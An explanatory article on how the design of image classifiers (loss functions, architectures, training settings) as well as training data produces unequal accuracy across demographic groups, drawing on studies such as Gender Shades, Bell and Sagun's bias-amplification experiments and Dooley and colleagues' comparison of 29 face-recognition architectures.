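# How the design of an image classifier, and not only its training data, produces unequal accuracy across groups

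## Where unequal accuracy can enter an image classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as harmless mole or melanoma. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which choose a category through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, by repeatedly correcting the network on pictures labeled with the right answer. Some classifiers make more mistakes on one group of people than on another. The usual explanation is that too few of the training pictures show people from the group that fares worse. But an engineer also decides how to crop the pictures, how to arrange the network and which mistakes to penalize most in training. Any of these choices can create a gap in accuracy, even when every group supplies the same number of images.

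### One photograph, from file to label

Before a network judges whether the person in a portrait is smiling, for example, preprocessing software usually finds the face, crops out the rest, shrinks the crop to a standard size (224 by 224 pixels is common) and perhaps compresses the file. The engineer chooses the crop, the resolution and the strength of the compression, and no later step can recover the detail lost in preprocessing.

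The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights, often three by three, slides across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results, so a high sum marks a spot where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge. The next layer does the same to those sums, and after a few dozen layers the patterns are as large as a mouth or a whole face. An attention layer instead works on patches of the image. For each pair of patches, it computes how much one should contribute to the updated description of the other, so it can combine the corner of an eye with the corner of a mouth in a single layer. Every architecture, or arrangement of layers, has an inductive bias, meaning that it learns some patterns more readily than others from the same data.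 Convolution, for example, favours local patterns.

Most networks shrink their grids by pooling, which replaces several neighbouring values with one. For the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, maximum pooling keeps 0.9, while average pooling gives 0.325, so the choice determines whether one strong response is preserved or diluted. The backbone is the part of the network that turns the image into a final list of numbers, often a few thousand of them, called features. Engineers rarely train a backbone from scratch. They usually take one that has already been trained on a large general dataset (pretraining), and they inherit whatever skews it has.

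The last layer turns the features into a score for each category, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The engineer sets the threshold, which is the minimum probability at which the program reports a category. For a smile, it might be 50 percent or 80 percent.

Training uses a loss function, which measures each error as a number. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training then adjusts every weight thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss. The engineer chooses the size of the adjustment (the learning rate) and when to stop.

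Averaging the loss over all training images can favor the larger group. Suppose group B supplies a tenth of the images, and a change to the weights would lower the loss by 0.02 on each image of group A but raise it by 0.10 on each image of group B. The average loss would fall by 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.008, so training would make the change. If the groups had equal numbers of images, the same change would raise the average by 0.04, and training would not make it. A loss based only on the worse-off group would prevent the change in both cases. The harm to group B therefore depends on both the skewed data and the averaging. Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists this among the ways training itself can introduce bias, because the majority's errors dominate when the data are skewed and the loss function treats all errors alike.

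Engineers train face recognition networks as classifiers, even though the people a system is used on were mostly not in its training data. Each person in the training set is one category, perhaps ten thousand in all, and the loss pushes the network to give photographs of the same person similar features. After training, the engineers remove the last layer, keep the backbone and compare faces by the distance between their features. In verification, the system compares two photographs, such as one of a traveller and one from a passport, and accepts the pair if the distance falls below a threshold. If the faces of one group lie closer together in feature space, a shared threshold will produce more false matches in that group. In identification, the system ranks a whole gallery by distance from one photograph, and the typical error is to rank a stranger above the right person.

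### Counting errors group by group

The table gives invented results for the smile classifier on 100 test portraits from each of two groups. In each group 50 people are smiling.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces labelled "smiling" | 46 of 50 | 36 of 50 | |
| Unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 | |
| True positive rate | 92% | 72% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
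| Accuracy | 92% | 84% | 8 points |

The accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers, is 8 points here. It hides a 20-point gap in the true positive rate, the share of real smiles that the classifier finds. The false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that it wrongly labels as smiling, differs by 4 points in the opposite direction, in B's favour. Which gap matters depends on the use. For a melanoma detector, it is the gap in the true positive rate, because a missed melanoma can be fatal.

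Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 84 percent. It should be reported with the accuracy gap because an engineer can close the gap by making the classifier less accurate for other groups. If A's accuracy also dropped to 84 percent, the gap would disappear without helping anyone in B.

Researchers use "bias" to mean both uneven performance across groups and predictions that depend on the group. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviews 415 papers and finds persistent confusion between the two meanings. The table contains both kinds of bias. Besides having an accuracy gap, the classifier labels 50 people in A as smiling and only 38 in B, although the two groups smile equally often. Predictions can also differ by group without an accuracy gap. If 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B were smiling, a perfect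 classifier would label the groups very differently but be equally accurate for both.

### What "balanced" can mean

Balanced data usually means that the training set has as many images of group A as of group B. The proportions of the labels may still differ between the groups. If 80 percent of A's portraits show a smile and only 30 percent of B's do, the network can lower its loss by using signs of group membership as a clue to smiling, and it will then tend to miss smiles in B. Giving both groups the same share of smiling portraits removes that clue. Even then, B's photographs may be darker or blurrier, or show more faces from the side. Fully balanced data would also have no differences between the groups in lighting, pose, image quality or anything else that affects the task, but checking this requires labels for all of these factors.

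Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured how much gender information can remain after labels are balanced between men and women. They used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, whose labels name activities such as cooking. They discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women, then trained a standard 50-layer convolutional network to predict the labels, a task that did not involve gender. To measure the gender information in the labels themselves, they trained a second network, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in the picture from the object labels alone. It was right 67.7 percent of the time on the original COCO and 53.2 percent on the balanced version, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

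When the attacker worked from the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, it still reached 63.2 percent on the balanced data. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues randomly altered the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, and from those the attacker reached only 52.9 percent. They call the 10.4-point difference bias amplification. Balancing the data did not usefully change this amplification, which had been 9.9 points before balancing. On imSitu, it went from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

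Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabeled features still differed between the genders. For example, if children appear in many cooking pictures and appear more often with women than with men, a network that uses children as a sign of cooking will over-predict cooking for women. This is a conjecture, because they did not label the children and balance those too. Some of the 10 points may also come from the comparison itself, because the attacker received the classifier's raw scores in one case and yes-or-no labels in the other, and raw scores carry more information. Leakage of gender is what Li and colleagues call dependence on the group, and the experiment did not measure whether the classifier was less accurate for women.

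Wang and colleagues also changed the classifier's design while keeping the original, unbalanced COCO images. They added a term to the loss that penalised the classifier whenever a second, small network could predict gender from the classifier's features. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while F1, a common accuracy score, fell by about 1.2 points. Combining the new loss with the balanced images reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but the balanced set was only about a quarter of the size of the original, which made the classifier much less accurate.

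### The argument over data and design

The argument that data is the main cause of unequal accuracy draws much of its support from an audit of commercial software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as female or male. The test set held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned the skin types. The programs mislabelled between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" labels that are wrong. Its figures are consistent only if the error rate is the share of a group's faces that were mislabelled.) Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern,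 because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men but mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women.

Because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated their analysis on South Africa alone, where lighter- and darker-skinned members of parliament sat for the same kind of photograph. The pattern held, with Microsoft's program mislabelling 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned South African women and no one from any other group. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. They suggested that darker skin goes along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The suggestion is reasonable, and two public face datasets they examined were 79.6 and 86.2 percent lighter-skinned. But the companies had not disclosed their training data or much about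 their methods, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not test the suggestion or determine whether design contributed to the gap.

The disagreement over whether data alone explains bias became public in June 2020, over PULSE, an image generator rather than a classifier. PULSE takes a blurred face and searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces, for a sharp face that would look the same when blurred. When a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and predicted that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then at Google, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In the exchange, which The Gradient collected, LeCun answered that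 he had never meant data were the only cause, and also listed features, architecture, the objective and deployment. But he wrote that choosing a convolutional network over a simpler model would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain kinds of people. Gebru's point was also wider than network design. VentureBeat reported that, in the tutorial she referred him to, she argued that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics.

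The evidence on PULSE itself mostly favours LeCun. Its developers, Menon, Damian and colleagues, report in *PULSE* (2020) that varying the region the program searched and restarting the search from random points made no difference. They traced the problem to StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6 percent of its faces were white. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces out of the same StyleGAN by changing the search, but the evidence is a handful of pictures. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) describes a test close to LeCun's Senegal experiment, in which a later StyleGAN was given training sets with different shares of Black and white faces and produced faces in nearly the same proportions. That finding is about which faces a generator produces and doesn't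 show how accurately a classifier classifies the faces it receives.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that because every machine learning engineer accepts that architecture, loss function and learning rate affect accuracy on a test set, we should expect them to affect how errors fall across groups too. The essay cites experiments in which shrinking a trained network, or training it under privacy protections that add noise, reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, since networks learn rare and difficult features late. Changing the design may also be more practical than repairing the data, which requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having labels for them. That is seldom possible with millions of images. Hooker describes harm as a product of both data and design. Most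 of the essay's examples involve groups that are rare in the data, so they show design worsening the effects of an existing imbalance. The essay does not settle whether design can create a gap when groups are equally represented.

In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022, posted online in 2025), the philosopher Catherine Stinson addresses the objection that an algorithm can't be biased because it is mathematics. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is to blame for it, and treats an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but Toronto-area schools used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. The data contained no errors to correct, yet the children who waited two extra weeks had names late in the alphabet, and most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian.

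Stinson's more technical example is k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that the points are, overall, as close as possible to their cluster's centre. If the points form one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off, k-means with two clusters can put both centres in the large group and leave the small one far from either. With the same points, a modified objective gives each group its own centre. The example is enough to establish Stinson's claim that a rule can be a location of bias, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a working face classifier. Stinson accepts the shortage of darker and female faces as the explanation for the *Gender Shades* results.

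### Holding the data fixed

A test of design must keep the training images, labels and test set fixed, change one design choice, then retrain the classifier and measure whether the gap changes. LeCun's Senegal example does the reverse, keeping the design and swapping the data. Each version needs several runs, because random starting weights and image order can change the results even when the design stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they altered the loss, but they measured leakage rather than accuracy. Dooley and colleagues compared 29 face recognition architectures, and Bell and Sagun found that a gap still grew on a race-balanced face dataset.

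If the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the design choice affects the gap on those data, but the data may also contribute. For example, a skewed dataset might give an accuracy gap of 10 points with one architecture and 6 with another, while a balanced dataset gives 1 point with either. Changing the architecture first would reduce the gap by 4 points, and then changing the data would reduce it by 5. Changing the data first would reduce it by 9 points, and then changing the architecture would have no effect. Both sets of measurements are correct, because when data and design interact in this way, neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

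## A race-balanced face dataset on which the gap still grew

A classifier can be less accurate for one of two groups even when both supply equal numbers of training images. That group's pictures may be harder to classify, or the problem may arise when one network has to learn both groups, because what helps with one interferes with the other. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing networks trained on a single group with networks trained on both. On some balanced datasets, the gap was larger when the groups shared a network, and how much larger depended on the network's design.

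### Simplicity bias

Many different rules give the right answer on every training picture, so a training set never completely determines a classifier. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler rules, such as those whose output changes gradually as the picture changes. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, a form of inductive bias.

A network's tendency to rely on easier clues could produce an accuracy gap. In an invented example, a network sorts portraits into people under and over 60. Grey hair is easier to detect than wrinkles because it is a large, plain patch of colour, while wrinkles are fine lines that vary with pose and lighting. If grey hair is a good sign of age in group A, but many older people in group B dye or cover their hair, a network that relies on hair will do well on A and miss older people in B. Wrinkles might have worked for both groups. Including equal numbers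 of portraits from each group doesn't help much, because hair is still the easier clue and works for half the pictures.

Experiments on untrained networks show that architecture alone can produce simplicity bias, which many researchers have attributed to the training procedure. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) focus on the ReLU, a common step between layers that replaces every negative number with zero. They used a second training loop to design a replacement for each dataset. On four standard image collections, the replacements barely improved accuracy, so the ReLU's simplicity bias seems close to ideal for that kind of task. But when the pictures contained two competing clues, replacing the ReLU could change which clue the network used. An engineer who looks only at average accuracy therefore has little reason to try an alternative, even where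 one would be more accurate for some group.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy tends to be higher when the strength of the simplicity bias suits the task. A stronger simplicity bias also pushed the network towards low-frequency features, which are broad patterns rather than fine detail.

Earlier work had linked simplicity bias to networks' tendency to learn the majority class first and to their reliance on spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but are not what the task is about. Bell and Sagun argue more broadly that a network can favour any class or group that is simple for it at the expense of a complex one, even if neither is in the minority.

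### The gap apart and the gap together

To measure this, Bell and Sagun train networks of the same design in two ways. In one, each group has its own network, which never sees the other group. The difference in test accuracy between these two networks is the estimated gap, and it shows how much harder one group is for this design when nothing else competes for the network's weights. In the other, a single network learns both groups, and the difference in its accuracy between them is the observed gap. The amplification factor compares the two:

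k = observed gap ÷ estimated gap

Suppose the single-group networks reach 90 percent accuracy on group A and 80 percent on group B, and the joint network reaches 91 and 79 percent. The estimated gap is 10 points and the observed gap is 12, so k = 12/10 = 1.2. Joint training widened the gap if k is above 1 and narrowed it if k is below 1. In this example, 10 of the 12 points were present even when each group had its own network.

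The factor k can mislead because it leaves out how accurate the networks are. If the joint network had reached 97 percent on A and 85 percent on B, k would still be 1.2, even though accuracy on B would be five points higher than with a network of its own. Like the accuracy gap itself, k should therefore be reported with worst-group accuracy.

### Thirty tasks made from CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 tiny photographs of 100 kinds of object, with equally many of each. It has no demographic groups, so Bell and Sagun made up their own. They sampled 30 tasks, each with two groups of two classes. In one task, for example, a network might have to tell apples from buses (group A) and oaks from maples (group B), using the same yes-or-no output for both. Group sizes and labels are balanced, but oaks and maples are harder to tell apart than apples and buses.

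In these tests, k is the slope of a regression with control variables, not a plain ratio. With a slope of 1.2, a task whose estimated gap is 10 points larger than another's would have an observed gap about 12 points larger. The slope was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network from the 1990s. On the same pictures, ResNet-18 tended to widen the gap and LeNet tended to narrow it.

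If the margins are standard errors, the figure for ResNet-18 is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large about one time in nine. The difference between the two architectures is 0.35, nearly three times its combined margin. These experiments are therefore better evidence that k depends on the architecture than that ResNet-18 amplifies gaps.

LeNet's low value of k is not a reason to choose it. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on a two-class task, so a weak network that does little better than guessing for either group can have only a small gap between them. Suppose LeNet reached 74 and 68 percent with separate networks and 66 and 61 percent with a joint one. The gap would shrink from 6 points to 5, giving k = 0.83, even though both groups lost at least seven points of accuracy. Engineers who choose a network by its average accuracy would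 pick ResNet-18, which would be the right choice for most purposes.

Bell and Sagun also varied four design choices without changing the type of network. Width is the number of patterns that each layer can detect. Early stopping ends training before the network has completely fitted its training pictures. Weight decay adds a term to the loss that penalizes large weights, and a gradient penalty adds one that penalizes steep gradients, so both push training towards smoother solutions. Engineers normally set all four based on average accuracy. The results for width and training time do not fit easily with the theory that came later.

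### Faces by race and household objects by income

FairFace is a collection of face photographs assembled to represent seven racial categories about equally. Crowd workers labeled the photographs by race, gender and age, so careful authors write "Black-annotated" rather than "Black". Bell and Sagun trained networks to classify age using equal numbers of images per group, and they matched the age distributions across groups so that race did not help predict age.

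Training the groups on a shared network still changed the gap, amplifying the disparity against Black-annotated images and reducing it for white-annotated ones. If this change came only from a general feature of joint training, such as the larger number of images the network sees, we would expect k to move in the same direction for both groups.

Bell and Sagun did not match gender across racial groups, however, so one group could contain more women, or more older women, than another. Such an imbalance, or a difference in the photographs, could explain why one group is harder to classify to begin with, and possibly why it loses more accuracy when the groups share a network.

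Their other real-world test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, with the household's income recorded. A stove in a poor home may be an open fire, which looks nothing like a stove in a rich one. The groups were income levels, and again the gap was worse than the single-group classifiers had led them to expect. Here they did not train a whole network. They took features from a ResNet that had learned from ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and trained only the final classifier. (The main text gives the backbone as ResNet-18 and the appendix as ResNet-50.)

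ImageNet's photographs come disproportionately from the United States and Europe, so the pretrained features may describe objects in richer homes better even before the balanced training begins. But the estimated and observed gaps are both based on these features, so a skew in them should raise both gaps and cannot by itself explain a k above 1.

### How much the comparison can bear

With balanced data, each single-group network trains on half as many images as the joint network, so the comparison changes both whether the groups share a network and how many images it learns from. An experimenter can't match both the total number of images and the number per group. Doubling the images for the single-group networks matches the total, but then each network trains on twice as many images of its own group as the joint network does.

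*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) works out the estimated and observed gaps mathematically for a simplified model, in which some of the movement in k comes from the number of images alone. In such models, test error often peaks when there are just enough adjustable numbers to reproduce every training answer, because fitting the noise as well then distorts the model. Suppose there are 10,000 training images, 5,000 from each group. A model with about 5,000 adjustable numbers has its highest test error when trained on one group, which inflates the estimated gap and pushes k below 1. A model with about 10,000 has its highest test error when trained on both, which inflates the observed gap and pushes k above 1. (The peaks appear only when the images have enough features relative to the number of images.) The same data can therefore push k in either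 direction, depending on the size of the model.

The estimated gap is above zero in the cases that matter, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in the images and would be there under any design. This limits what we can conclude about design from k. But the estimated gap also comes from a particular network, and which classes are hard depends to a fair extent on the network. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 pretrained backbones on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, which have roughly equal numbers of images, and ranked the classes by accuracy for each backbone. Between two backbones, an average of 31 percent of the classes moved by more than 100 places, although the images were the same. These are classes of objects, not groups of people, and the backbones may have differed in their training as well as their architecture, so the figure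 doesn't isolate the effect of layers.

### Why equal numbers need not give equal accuracy

Much of the theory assumes that one group is smaller, so a gap between groups of equal size needs a different explanation. For example, in *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training can produce a model that has learned little beyond the majority's traits, and they calculate a minimum amount of extra training that the minority needs.

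A small calculation, simplified from the model that Subramonian and colleagues analyse, gives the idea. Reduce each picture to a single number x, and let the correct answer be x for group A and 2x for group B. The model may only multiply x by one number, w, for everybody. Its average squared error on a group is then

v × (w − correct multiplier)²

where v is the average of x² in that group and measures how widely the group's pictures spread. Let v be 2 for A and 1 for B. With equal groups, training looks for the w that makes 2(w − 1)² + (w − 2)² as small as possible, and the answer is w = 4/3. The error is 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 for A and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 for B. The groups are the same size and nobody's labels are wrong, yet B has twice the error. A model for each group would have found the exact multiplier and made no errors at all.

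The data contain two different rules, and the design forces the model to compromise between them. A more flexible model that could tell from the picture which rule applies would not need to compromise. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proves more generally that if a class of models cannot represent an accurate solution for some group, neither more data nor a better training procedure will remove the disparity. Than also proves that a finite training sample can create a disparity even when the data contain no noise and a perfectly accurate and fair solution exists, so a gap on balanced data does not prove that the architecture is poor.

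Subramonian and colleagues study a richer version, with many features, noisy labels, a limited number of examples and a model of adjustable size. They define the gaps as Bell and Sagun do, except that they use squared error in place of accuracy. Their formulas predict k above 1 for equal groups under a range of conditions, without any spurious correlation, and simulations agreed closely with the formulas. Amplification was strongest when a large model had about as many features as training examples. (They also use the theory to examine a finding by Sagawa and colleagues, that larger models can harm minority groups when misleading features are present.)

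This theory gives the FairFace result only limited support. Bell and Sagun both helped write the paper, so it is not independent work. The model is linear, and the paper warns that some causes of amplification may be different in real networks. Its predictions about model size and training time also differ from what Bell and Sagun had measured earlier. In the theory, k is close to 1 after brief training. With further training, it rises for a model that has more adjustable numbers than examples and falls for one that has fewer, with exceptions when the two counts are close. That would make early stopping a remedy for large networks, but an engineer shouldn't rely on it while theory and experiment disagree.

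Subramonian and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they trained one convolutional network on both groups instead of a separate network on each. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to classify whether each digit was below five, after flipping 5 percent of the training labels on red digits and 25 percent on green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A joint network did about equally well on both colours, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels carried over to the green digits. Their theory had also predicted this. This result is relevant to FairFace, where the age labels are partly guesswork and may be less reliable for some groups than for others. If the visible signs of age are the same across groups, unequal label noise should make k smaller, so it is a poor explanation for amplification.

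Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, found a similar benefit from pooling, which they call positive transfer. In their model, each of two groups is a cloud of points with its own rule for the labels, and a single linear classifier labels both. When the rules were similar enough and one group supplied only a tenth of the data, that group usually did better with the joint classifier than with one trained only on its own data. At intermediate dataset sizes, the larger group gained too. So k above 1 does not imply that splitting the data would help anyone.

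The same model is evidence for the view that data matter most. In the tests where the two clouds were equally wide, the accuracy gap vanished once the groups were the same size. When one cloud was wider, that group did worse even when the groups were the same size. In some settings, a narrow group with a tenth of the data had the higher accuracy.

In the multiplier example, though, the wider group did better. The theories differ on spread because its effect depends on how labels are assigned. If a group's label depends on which side of a centre a picture falls, a wide spread puts more pictures far from the dividing line and gives training a stronger signal. If the label depends on which centre a picture belongs to, spread is noise. Kaushik and colleagues analyse the second case, for two classes with a linear classifier. If m is the distance from the centre of a class to the dividing line,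 and s is the spread of the class across that line, the error rate is the share of a bell curve that lies more than m/s standard deviations above its mean. With m = 2 and s = 1 it is 2.3 percent, and doubling the spread raises it to 15.9 percent. On the 11 backbones, classes with more widely spread features tended to have lower accuracy. Each backbone produces its own features, so a class can be compact in one network and scattered in another.

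### The lead can change during training

A single value of k after training can hide a good deal. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, followed the accuracy gap step by step in a linear classifier that learns from two clouds of points, each with its own rule. In the simplest version the clouds have the same centre. The group with the wider spread improves faster at first. At the end of training, provided the learning rate is small, the classifier leans towards the group for which

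share of the data × standard deviation

is larger. They checked this with a small network that had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group of digits supplied 10 percent of the images but had five times the spread, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 against 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. As the formula predicts, the small group led early on and the large group overtook it.

If the groups are the same size, the shares cancel and the wider group leads throughout training. The lead could still switch between equal groups if their clouds have different centres and the labels within each are uneven. The theory then adds an early phase that favours the narrower group, before the wider one catches up, so early stopping would partly determine which group ends up ahead.

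Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of objects, using CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. They put four classes in each group and measured spread by average brightness. The network did better on the brighter group, and the darker group had to make up more than half of the images to reach the same loss. Changing the groups' shares made almost no difference until late in training. If that holds for larger networks, an engineer who stops training early will gain little from rebalancing the dataset.

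### More images for the group that does worse

Bell and Sagun offer two remedies that abandon equal numbers. One is to supply about 1.6 times as much data for the disadvantaged group. The other is oversampling, which shows the network that group's existing pictures more often. Oversampling requires no data collection, but it only makes errors on those pictures count for more and adds no new faces. Under the rule from Jain and colleagues, 1.6 times as many images would exactly offset a spread 1.6 times narrower. The right ratio would then depend on the dataset and the network, so 1.6 should not be taken as a general recipe.

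Extra data does not always help, either. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) further trains one already trained model on datasets with different shares of a given group and measures the group's accuracy. It repeats this for many attributes of the same images, whereas earlier studies compared one or two. Changing a group's share of the data affects accuracy for some groups but hardly does for others. The proposed explanation is separability, meaning how distinct the groups already are in the model's features. If a network represents two groups in nearly the same way, it learns about both from images of either, so changing the mix has little effect.

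Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the FairFace or Dollar Street experiments by December 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns FairFace's composition. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares gender classifiers trained on FairFace, another public face collection and BalancedFace, which has more even numbers for each combination of attributes, such as race and gender. The BalancedFace classifier was slightly less accurate overall, but its true positive rates were more consistent, particularly for Black and Southeast Asian women. Bell and Sagun studied a different task and held the data fixed, whereas this comparison changes the data. It still gives more reason to consider whether unmatched gender affected their result. Repeating the age test with gender matched within each racial group would show how much of the amplification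 remains.

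## Layer structure: 29 face recognition architectures compared

Bell and Sagun's results for ResNet-18 and LeNet suggested that a network's design affects the gap between two groups, but two networks are a small sample. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, trained 29 architectures to recognise faces and measured how differently each one performed on men and women. They concluded that bias is inherent in the architectures, and they used an automated search to design networks with smaller gaps. The choice of network affected the gap in their experiments, but on one of the two datasets, the best network from the search still had an error rate for women more than twice that for men.

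### The 355 training runs

The photographs came from two public collections. CelebA has more than 200,000 images of 10,177 people, and VGGFace2 has 3.1 million images of 9,131 people. Both include labels for perceived gender. Dooley and colleagues took a gender-balanced subset of each, but they do not specify whether they balanced the number of people, the number of photographs or both. Each training label is one person, so men and women have no labels in common and there are no label proportions to match between them.

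The architectures ranged from ResNets and small networks built for phones to vision transformers, which use attention. Dooley and colleagues trained each one with three margin losses (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace), which train the network to keep different people a set distance apart in feature space. They also varied the learning rate and the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights in response to errors. This gave 9 to 13 combinations per architecture and 355 training runs in total.

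To test a network, they took each test photograph and looked for the nearest other photograph in feature space. If it showed someone else, they counted an error. They also recorded the photograph's rank, which is the number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than the right person does. A rank of 0 means a correct match. Their main measure of fairness is

rank disparity = | average rank for men − average rank for women |

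Suppose three test photographs of men have ranks 0, 1 and 2, and two of women have ranks 0 and 6. The average rank is 1 for men and 3 for women, so the rank disparity is 2, even though the network was wrong on two of the three men and only one of the two women. Rank disparity depends on how far off the errors are, which matters if an investigator reads down a list of candidates, but one very bad match can outweigh several near misses. Because it is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which gender the network did worse on. And because ranks tend to be higher when there are more photographs to search, a value from CelebA can't be compared with one from VGGFace2.

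Among models with an error rate below 30 percent, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network doesn't guarantee a small disparity. Low error did go with low disparity among the ten VGGFace2 models with error rates below 5 percent. Only three CelebA models were that accurate, and the pattern didn't hold for them. The number of weights in a network did not correlate significantly with any of the study's five fairness measures.

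A model is Pareto-optimal on two goals if no other model beats it on one without doing worse on the other. For example, a model with 4 percent error and a disparity of 0.3 and a model with 5 percent error and a disparity of 0.2 can both be Pareto-optimal. A model with 6 percent error and a disparity of 0.4 is not, because it is worse than either of them on both goals. On CelebA, the Pareto-optimal models were versions of DPN, TNT, ReXNet, VoVNet and ResNet. On VGGFace2, they were all versions of DPN or ReXNet. The best settings also varied by architecture. Xception65 did best with ArcFace, while Inception-ResNet did best with MagFace or CosFace.

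These results make it hard to call any architecture fair in itself, because its ranking depends on the photographs and the training settings. Some of the spread is also due to chance. When Dooley and colleagues retrained the leading models with three random seeds, a few, including VoVNet, gave very different results across runs.

### Searching for a fairer network

The Dual Path Network, or DPN, had the lowest error on both datasets, so Dooley and colleagues used it as the starting point for their search. A DPN carries features forward along two paths, one that reuses features from earlier layers and one that adds new ones. It consists mostly of a block of three successive convolutions, with windows of 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1, repeated many times.

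The search could replace each of the three convolutions with any of nine operations, which combined a window size (1×1, 3×3 or 5×5) with normalisation before the convolution, after it or not at all. (Normalisation rescales a layer's numbers to a standard average and spread.) This allowed 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible blocks. The search also chose one of the three margin losses, one of three optimizers and a learning rate from anywhere within a range.

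Training every combination would have taken too long, so the search program, SMAC, used the results so far to predict which untried combinations were promising. It first trained candidates for 25 passes through the data, then trained only the better ones for longer, up to 100 passes. It combined error and rank disparity into a single score to compare them. Dooley and colleagues ran one search per dataset, which produced three networks for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. They then retrained these networks with three seeds and tested them on photographs that the search had not used.

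The digits in each network's name identify the three operations in its block. SMAC_301 has a 3×3 convolution followed by two 1×1 convolutions. Two of the CelebA networks, SMAC_000 and SMAC_010, use only 1×1 convolutions, while SMAC_680 has two 5×5 convolutions and one 1×1. Dooley and colleagues report that the search tended to select a 3×3 convolution followed by normalisation, but by their own numbering none of the four networks contains that operation. The search found several networks that did well, but no single design for a fair layer.

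The search also changed the layers and the training settings together. Two of the winning configurations used SGD with learning rates of about 0.28 and 0.32, while the standardised SGD runs in the earlier comparison used 0.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better tuning. Separating the effect of the layers from that of tuning would require training the plain DPN with the same search over losses, optimizers and learning rates.

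### Do the new networks win?

Dooley and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones, with and without three existing remedies for bias. Label flipping deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the better-off group. Another remedy uses a different margin for the worse-off group, and the third strips gender information from the features. The table shows the results without any remedy and with label flipping.

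| Trained on | Network | Error | Rank disparity | Error, labels flipped | Rank disparity, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 | 5.87% | 0.32 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 | 5.73% | 0.45 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 | 5.75% | 0.44 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
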